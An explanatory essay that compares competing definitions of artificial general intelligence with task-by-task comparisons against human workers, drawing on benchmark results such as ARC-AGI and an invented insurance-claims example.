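# Judging AI by definitions of AGI or by the average human on practical tasks

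## What AGI means, and what a comparison with human workers asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. People who use the term agree on about that much, but differ over which people, which tasks and how well the machine has to do. These differences matter most when an AI system makes a mistake. One observer concludes that the system is not AGI yet, another replies that human workers make mistakes too, and often they are applying different tests. The question became hard to avoid in September 2026, when two of the industry's best-known executives said, three days apart, that AGI had arrived.

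On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer software much as a person does. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). He believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, without saying which definition he meant. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noted that it no longer has contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment but now thinks it came in bits and pieces, as reported in *OpenAI launches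 GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026).

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. That Sunday he posted on X that AGI was here (Roytburg, 2026; Revell, 2026). He had also told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI already existed, but Fridman had offered him an odd criterion, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang probably meant something different by AGI in March than he did in his post on X.

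A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, reviewed the evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper points out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It then compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In one of the newer proposals, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

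Astra's results vary widely by task. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which measures whether a model can carry out a multi-step workflow. People can use these scores to support either verdict. It is also unclear which system the claim is about. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof and that Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society notes that the proof is still open to independent scrutiny, and reasonably objects to crediting Astra with what a different system produced. Overall, it finds that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

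The closest result to a direct comparison with people came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places an AI agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores because the testers used two harnesses, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site, that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

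### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about military technology. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Legg suggested it for a book by Ben Goertzel, and it became the title. In the book, AGI meant a system with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve problems its builders had not foreseen.

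Gubrud's definition combined likeness to a human mind with usefulness wherever an employer or an army would otherwise need a person. The book dropped both criteria, so a machine could meet Goertzel's definition without being as good as any person at any particular task.

The people who took up the term AGI did so at a time when talk of building thinking machines got you taken for "a nutcase", as Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. They expected machines to pass the human level eventually and saw nothing special about that level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". The meaning has since drifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean either superintelligence, AI that far exceeds even the best people across most or all cognitive tasks, or something like consciousness. He treats generality and level of ability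 as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task and the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate. On that reasoning, he and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI was already here, and a later article in Nature defends the same conclusion.

### The main definitions

Legg and Marcus Hutter left people out of it. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* they wrote that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they set that definition beside informal ones from other researchers. They also gave it a mathematical form. For an agent π the score is

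Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here μ runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, each with its own rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale with a fixed maximum. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Simpler environments have shorter programs and count for more, since each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An agent that plays chess very well but does badly in all other environments gets a low score, because chess is only one term in an infinite sum.

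Nobody can compute this number exactly, because no procedure finds K for every environment. The scale also has no point marked "human". *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), still uses the score to think about a continuum on which AGI and superintelligence are two regions far apart and the exact borders do not matter much. The score does not help determine whether Astra has crossed a threshold.

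Legg and Hutter considered adding a limit on resources to their definition but rejected it as "either superfluous, or wrong". Other researchers disagree. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the field, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet, or use vast computing power to answer a simple query. An employer comparing AI with human workers would probably agree with Bach, if only because the employer pays for those resources.

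OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, splits this definition into breadth and autonomy, and judges that GPT-6 Astra went further on autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes.

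The Charter's definition comes closest of all to a comparison with workers, made across most of the economy and added up. But it doesn't specify who the "humans" are. Outperforming humans at bookkeeping might mean doing better than bookkeepers, or better than adults who have never kept a ledger. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) raise two other difficulties in *Levels of AGI*. Some things that people count as intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. And if the measure is economic value actually produced, a system that could do the work would still fail if law or custom kept it out of the workplace.

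The wording also changes in retelling. Forlini gives OpenAI's former definition as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work *as well as or better than* humans. Replacing "most" with "all" makes the standard much harder to meet, while accepting performance equal to that of humans makes it easier. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports a looser OpenAI definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which no longer mentions work or autonomy.

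**Definitions by human level.** Legg has described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. This is a modest bar, since it excludes tasks that only a few people can do. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, observed that this description leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". They set several thresholds instead of one, and rate a system on breadth (the range of tasks it covers) and performance (the share of people it outperforms on those tasks).

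| Level | Performance | Narrow systems, as rated in 2023 | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people do the work) |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
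| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The ratings are three years old and only of historical interest, but the structure has lasted better. Above the Emerging level, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI has to reach the median of such adults on *most* cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

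Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions of AGI on their scale. They put Legg's at the Competent level, OpenAI's Charter at Virtuoso, which corresponds to the top 1% of skilled adults, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim at Emerging. People using these three standards could therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Mistakes count against a system in this scheme, but a single mistake does not disqualify it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but not as Virtuoso, because it produced unreadable text and hands with the wrong number of fingers. To show that a system is *not* AGI at a given level, they would want several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. They chose not to require a perfect record, since individual people also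 have uneven abilities and nobody doubts their general intelligence.

Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis leads, has since described a stricter standard. Burnell and colleagues define the historic milestone as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have". They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition, and propose comparing a system with a broad sample of adults on each. They argue that a serious weakness in any one faculty will probably leave a system unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. The change from "most" in 2023 to "all" in 2026 is large, since a system with superb reasoning but no lasting memory might meet the earlier standard but would certainly fail the later one.

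### A score for the well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most concrete attempt so far to score how close an AI is to AGI. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its proficiency in each. To identify what such an adult can do, the paper takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists assembled from about a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The broad abilities divide into narrower ones, which are measured using tasks adapted from tests for people.

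| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving novel problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
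| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5, the stronger of the two models, is now several model generations old, but its profile still shows how an average can hide large gaps between abilities. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing memories. Researchers call such a profile jagged, meaning that a system excels at some hard things and fails at some easy ones.

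The storage tests check whether a system can learn something new and retain it, such as the gist of a story after a delay or a correction that someone gave it last week, without a reminder. Almost any adult can do this. Language models of that period learned during training, and their internal settings stayed fixed afterward. They could use the text of a conversation while it lasted, but they retained nothing once it ended. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on these tests.

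That zero was GPT-5's largest loss and gets most of the attention, but it accounts for 10 of the 43 missing points. The model lost another 7 on speed and 6 each on working memory, retrieval and vision. With perfect memory storage and no other change, it would have scored 67. The zero matters because a system that has it cannot score above 90, however much it improves on the other nine abilities. Under this definition, a model that could prove great theorems but not remember proving them would not be AGI.

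*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge AGI claims, praises Hendrycks and colleagues for naming their reference group, the people whose performance sets the bar. It agrees that the systems they tested fail by that standard. But it separates the theory, which psychologists developed without any thought of judging AI, from the later choices about how to adapt the tests for machines, how to weight them and where to put the pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues made those choices, including the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. If the weight of memory storage were halved and the difference spread over the other nine abilities, the same GPT-5 would score about 60.

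Burnell and colleagues also criticize existing benchmarks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. A pass mark that stands for "a well-educated adult" would be more convincing if it were based on the measured performance of a sample of well-educated adults. Researchers use the term "human baseline" for a reference group's measured performance on the same tasks the AI gets.

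Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they measure "human-level AI", not economic value, so GPT-5's score of 57 does not mean that it can do 57% of anyone's job.

### Smarter than which humans?

With the definitions side by side it is easier to see where they part.

| Definition | Reference group | Range of tasks | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | The human brain | Nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence | Match or exceed |
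| Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence* | Nobody | All computable environments | None; a continuous score |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | "Humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Exceed |
| OpenAI's looser version, in The Next Web | "Humans", unspecified | "Generally" | Exceed |
| Legg's informal version | People in general | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do | Match |
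| Competent AGI, in Morris and colleagues | Adults who have the skill | Most cognitive tasks | Match or exceed the median |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Match or exceed |
| The milestone in Burnell and colleagues | Humans | All human cognitive capabilities | Match |
| AGI, in Genewein and colleagues | The median person | Most cognitive tasks | Match |

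"Smarter than humans" is the loosest entry and can mean almost any of the others. For example, the median adult in the world cannot read Portuguese, so a program that correctly translates half the clauses of a Portuguese lease into English is already smarter than humans in one sense. The standard is much higher if the comparison is limited to adults who read both languages. Genewein and colleagues equate their median-human AGI with the Competent level of Morris and colleagues, but the two standards match only for skills that nearly everyone has and differ widely for professional work.

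The standard can be raised again, to the best translators alive. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI and superintelligence, names three levels of AGI. "Weak" AGI performs at the level of an average person. "Partial" AGI performs most tasks at expert level, with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. Someone who says a system isn't AGI, meaning full AGI, doesn't contradict someone who says it is, meaning weak AGI.

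A higher standard compares AI with experts collectively rather than individually. Around this level AGI shades into superintelligence, and the boundary is no sharper than the others. Morris and colleagues call a general system superintelligent when it outperforms every individual person. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, follows them in a briefing that describes superintelligence as more capable than "100% of skilled humans".

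Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, under which a superintelligence must outperform large, well-coordinated groups. They suggest this might mean reliably doing better, in perhaps a tenth of the time, than tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They specify a date because better tools make people more capable, so "human performance" keeps changing. A human team with no limit on its tools could also always build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem. A system at expert level in everything, but no higher, would exceed their threshold for AGI but not reach the one for superintelligence.

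In the rest of this discussion, "the definition test" means checking whether a system satisfies a given one of these definitions. The result depends on the definition, so nobody can answer "is it AGI?" without first choosing one.

### The comparison with a worker

Employers usually ask a narrower question, whether a system can do a particular task as well as the people who do it now. This worker comparison measures one difference between the system and one group of workers on one task. The measure might be speed or cost per case, but it is often the error rate, the share of attempts that end in a wrong or unacceptable result.

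In an invented example, Dana and eleven colleagues are claims clerks at an insurance company. They read claims for water damage and decide whether to pay, refuse or send an assessor. The company takes 1,000 old claims for which senior reviewers have settled the right decision, and has the clerks decide them from scratch. They get 60 wrong, an error rate of 6%. The company then gives the same claims to ClaimReader, an AI system built for this task, which gets 40 wrong, or 4%. The AI's error rate on this task is two percentage points lower than that of these clerks.

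ClaimReader can do nothing else. It cannot follow the plot of a film, learn a card game, or remember from one day to the next what its operator told it. It falls far short of the Charter's definition, the Competent level and the standard of a well-educated adult, though the company may reasonably not care.

Suppose the company tries Generalist, a system that scores 100 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Generalist is AGI by their definition, but on the day of the comparison it gets 90 of the 1,000 claims wrong, 50% more than the clerks. These errors are consistent with its score, because a well-educated adult new to the job would not know how this insurer treats a slow leak behind a dishwasher, while Dana has dealt with a few hundred of them. Generalist has a working long-term memory, which a score of 100 requires, so it might well overtake her after a month on the job.

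Whether this second outcome is possible depends on the definition. It is possible whenever the reference group is less skilled than the workers. For example, well-educated adults are less skilled at handling claims than claims clerks are. It is also possible under the Charter, because "most" economically valuable work leaves room for exceptions, and water damage claims might be one. It is nearly impossible under the "full" AGI of *Keep the Future Human*, because a system at or beyond expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks should do Dana's tasks better than she does, at least in accuracy. Such a system could still cost more per claim than she does, but none of the definitions in the table includes price.

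The reverse inference does not hold. ClaimReader's win shows only how it compares with those twelve clerks on water-damage claims. A company that wanted to know about fire claims would have to run the comparison again, and if it replaced the clerks with trainees or its single best employee, the two-point lead might double or vanish. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues do not regard their own cognitive tests as a substitute for trying a system on the work someone plans to use it for.

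The worker's tools matter as well. Morris and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which are more informatively compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver the car would replace. If Dana normally works with software that flags suspicious invoices, testing her without it would overstate how well the machine compares with her.

Suppose one of ClaimReader's 40 errors is absurd. It refuses to pay for a burst pipe because the customer wrote "brust". A visitor sees the letter and says that this is plainly not AGI. The manager answers that the clerks made 60 errors on the same pile. Both statements are true, but they answer different questions. The visitor applied a definition test, which ClaimReader would have failed even with no errors. The manager applied a worker comparison, in which ClaimReader is ahead.

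## The view that AI is not AGI while it makes such mistakes

The visitor who saw the "brust" letter could argue that the system isn't AGI because of the kind of mistake it made. The clerks got 6% of the same claims wrong, and nobody concludes that clerks lack general intelligence. But anyone who can judge a water-damage claim can read past a typo. A system that judges claims well but fails on "brust" probably isn't doing what clerks do, and nobody can predict where it will fail next.

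The view is easy to defend for ClaimReader, which only ever did one job. It is more interesting when people apply it to systems like GPT-6 Astra, which do well on a huge range of tasks. Its defenders then have three arguments, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Failures on easy tasks

In an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, Hassabis tied this argument to how long it takes to find a flaw. At the time, anyone could find an obvious flaw in a chatbot within minutes, such as a high school math problem it got wrong or a basic game it couldn't play. With AGI, he said, a team of experts should need "a couple of months" to spot one, so he expects even AGI to have some flaws. Later that year he complained that Google's Gemini could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make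 simple mistakes in high school math, as Firstpost reported.

He would not call a system AGI just because it was consistent. He told Kantrowitz that matching what a typical person can do is an important milestone, but that he reserves "AGI" for a system with the range of the human brain at its best, and he gave Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie as examples.

Why should an easy failure count for more than a hard success? Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a reason in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). In people, one skill often predicts similar skills. A student who can solve hard word problems can solve simple ones, and examiners rely on this whenever they test a few things and certify many. With AI the prediction often fails. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

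1. General intelligence means that skill carries over from one task to similar ones, and especially to easier ones.
2. Current systems succeed at hard tasks and fail at easy ones nearby.
3. So their skill does not carry over in the way that generality requires.

Mitchell's best example is a word problem about kiwis. Oliver picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, double Friday's number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, since the smaller ones still count, but a solver who subtracts them gets 185. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks like this to simple problems, and all the models they tested did substantially worse than on the originals. Those models are old now, and the kiwi problem is too well known to be a useful test. The finding still shows that a high score can hide a failure to ignore irrelevant information, since all those models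 could do the arithmetic.

The weak point of the argument is that people are uneven too. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how much more uneven a model is. For each task they compute

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores. A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person tested. They cap extreme values, so that one wildly superhuman skill can't swamp everything else. The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a hard math contest and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, which brings the index down to 0.91. Two tasks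 are far too few to judge a model by, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration.

When abilities are scored relative to the human average, that average is smooth by definition, and so is any system that beats people by the same margin at everything. "Jagged" therefore means having a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people. A general intelligence unlike ours would look jagged by this measure, and people would look jagged if scored against it, so unevenness alone can't establish whether a system is AGI.

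The argument is stronger when its defenders focus on a system's floor, meaning how well it does on the tasks it is worst at. Morris and colleagues hold that the floor determines a system's level of AGI. On that reading, Astra's level depends on the easiest thing it can't do, however impressive its theorems are.

### Puzzles that are easy for people

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test this argument by experiment. François Chollet devised them, and ARC Prize, the organization that runs them, picks puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize keeps the puzzles it uses for scoring private so that developers can't train on them.

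*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. "Easy for people" here means that some ordinary people can solve each puzzle, not that any one person can solve them all. The average person tested scored about 60%.

OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2025. This was excellent evidence for the argument, because o3 could do difficult mathematics, yet random members of the public scored about twenty times as high. The evidence did not last. By that December, a startup called Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles by building on GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to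 ARC Prize's *Results*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 games. Frontier models scored under 1%. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz compared GPT-5.5's 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.18% with a human baseline of 100%. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, is stronger evidence for this view because it scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If ARC-AGI-2 had measured a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, one would expect GPT-5.6 to do better at simple games.

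| Released | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| | Average person tested | about 60% | about 48% (estimate) | |

Part of that collapse came from the test setup. OpenAI explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

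OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester scored 48%, which is below the human baseline of 100% because the two figures measure different things. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The median excludes people who got stuck, and about half of those who finished needed more actions. So in July the model trailed the average tester by about 10 points with its memory intact, and by about 35 without it. Both deficits are real, but they are much smaller than the gap between 0.4% and 100% that people were quoting in the spring.

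GPT-6 Astra then closed the gap within two months. With the adapted harness, it needed an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and has acknowledged that they did not.

Defenders of the argument can still cite the standard harness, where *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should solve the games under those conditions. But no human tester had to play that way, and the missing points mostly reflect how well a model chooses what to write down for itself, since the same model loses no points when it can keep its thoughts.

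In 2025, the ARC puzzles were good evidence that AI fails at what ordinary people find easy. They no longer are, though the claim may still hold for other tasks. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, which most office juniors can do by their second week. The post is one writer's reading of early feedback and gives no error rate, so it is much weaker evidence than the ARC scores were.

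### The charge of moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived find it exasperating that when AI passed a test skeptics had pointed to, the skeptics pointed to another. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. According to Faisal, it targets an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. If ordinary people still find the new tasks easy, the series will be testing what it always tested. If the tasks require inventions that most adults would never come up with, the standard will have risen from the average person to someone much cleverer.

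Defenders of this view answer the charge of moving the goalposts by saying that each test was only ever a necessary condition for AGI. Any AGI should be able to solve simple puzzles, so a system that can't solve them isn't AGI, but a system that can solve them may not be AGI either. Similarly, lawyers must be able to read, and also requiring a law degree doesn't move the goalposts. ARC Prize took this position in advance, writing at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It also points out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

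The rejoinder is logically sound, but it is too lenient toward skeptics. If failing a test is evidence against AGI, passing it must be at least some evidence for AGI. Suppose someone gives a new system a 20% chance of being AGI, and believes that any AGI would pass a certain test and that half of all lesser systems would too. If the system fails, the chance drops to zero. If it passes, the chance rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33%. A skeptic who lowers the estimate to zero after a failure but leaves it at 20% after a pass has miscalculated.

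The more easily a lesser system could pass, the less a pass should raise the chance that a system is AGI. If nine in ten lesser systems would pass, because developers have spent a year training for exactly this sort of puzzle, a pass raises the chance from 20% to only about 22%. Skeptics have some evidence that lesser systems can do well on such puzzles. An entrant in this year's ARC Prize contest built a model that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The model has 76 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, compared with about 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020. Nobody would call it a general intelligence, yet its score is more than ten times o3's.

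Skeptics, in turn, accuse believers of lowering the bar for AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus (of the ten-task list) argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that people with commercial motives later weakened the definition to high benchmark scores or a large share of economically useful work. They have a point about benchmark scores, but their argument about work is weaker because Gubrud's original definition already included usefulness at work.

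They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. The estimate covers the whole economy and depends on how fast companies adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. It also predates every system in the bottom three rows of the table above.

### The same answer from a different process

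Suppose AI ends up passing every test that anyone can think of. Some skeptics would still refuse the conclusion, for this reason:

1. Very different processes can produce the same output.
2. When a person gives a good answer, we infer intelligence partly because we know that a human mind produced it, in roughly the way that ours would.
3. A language model produces its answers in some other way.
4. So the same answers from a model do not support the same inference.

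Mistakes serve only as evidence for the argument's third step. An absurd error like the "brust" letter suggests that the correct answers also came from an unfamiliar process. But the argument would apply equally to a machine that never made an error, so it differs from the visitor's complaint.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the purest form of this view in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about a *Nature* comment that answers yes. He imagines a gigantic look-up table that lists every possible typed conversation up to any point, with a sensible next reply beside each. A machine finds the row that matches the conversation and prints the reply. The machine would converse as well as a person. Maudlin still thinks nobody would call the table intelligent, though the people who filled it in must have been.

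Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin knows this but considers it irrelevant, since he only wants to show that good output does not *guarantee* intelligence.

Maudlin also has an answer to the charge of bias. In a grocery store, you can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If you learned that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit, and that some might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough. For the same reason, we trust a person's good answers less if there might be a phone under the desk. Maudlin doesn't object to silicon itself, and would give more credit to a silicon-based alien than to a chatbot because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

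The table proves that output doesn't guarantee intelligence. But Maudlin describes the step from behavior to intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, and stored answers are a poor explanation for what today's systems do, since the models solved puzzles that ARC Prize had kept private. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

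More modest versions of the worry have better support. Mitchell recalls that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. This is an actual case of a system working somewhat like a look-up table. She also describes a neural network that classified skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions often had a ruler in them. Both systems got many answers right in ways that would fail on new cases. For similar reasons, she distrusts exams written for people, such as the bar exam, which are designed for candidates who have not memorized a large part of the internet.

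Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe two studies. In 1964, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. Nobody took this to mean that pigeons could reason about people. In a 2025 study, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was mixed or thin, however, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, citing the lack of corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give confident verdicts even then, including when the uncertainty was explicit in the material.

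This finding is useful, though perhaps not for the argument it is meant to support. How confident someone sounds is part of the output, so the study shows that people and models behave differently in ways the final label doesn't capture, and a good behavioral test could detect that. It doesn't show that different processes produce identical behavior. A developer could also train a model to hedge where people hedge, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues would presumably be no more satisfied.

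Salvaggio (2026), another critic of the *Nature* comment, takes the point about process further in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Language models are trained on human text, and he calls it circular to build a system to produce the signs of thought and then use those signs to test whether it thinks. He makes an exception for code, which either runs or doesn't, and sees little difference between a machine that codes and one that behaves as if it can. That exception covers much of what an employer wants from a machine.

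*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026) argues that language models are less mysterious than people, because we know, at least in principle, how a model works, and its mechanism already explains its behavior without any appeal to intelligence. To accept that a system is AGI, Vannacci would want evidence that its known mechanism cannot fully explain what it does. It is hard to see how any machine could provide this, since everything a machine does results from its mechanism. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, the same rule would also seem to imply that people aren't intelligent. Vannacci exempts people on the grounds that the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then the rule mostly restates that machines aren't people.

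### Learning from a mistake

The remaining argument is about learning from mistakes. If Dana refuses a claim because the customer wrote "brust" for "burst", a supervisor corrects her and she never does it again. She also won't refuse a claim that says "leek" for "leak", although nobody warned her about that typo. ClaimReader may make the same mistake the next time a customer writes "brust".

1. General intelligence includes learning from experience, and in particular from one's own mistakes.
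2. When a user corrects a deployed model, its internal settings stay as they were.
3. So it may repeat the mistake, and it lacks a part of general intelligence however few mistakes it makes.

This argument needs less guesswork than the other two because its second step describes how companies build and run these systems. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, which reflects the same gap. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Hassabis still listed this gap in April 2026 among the problems to solve before AGI, along with memory and consistency. He evidently thinks it will be solved soon, since by October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029.

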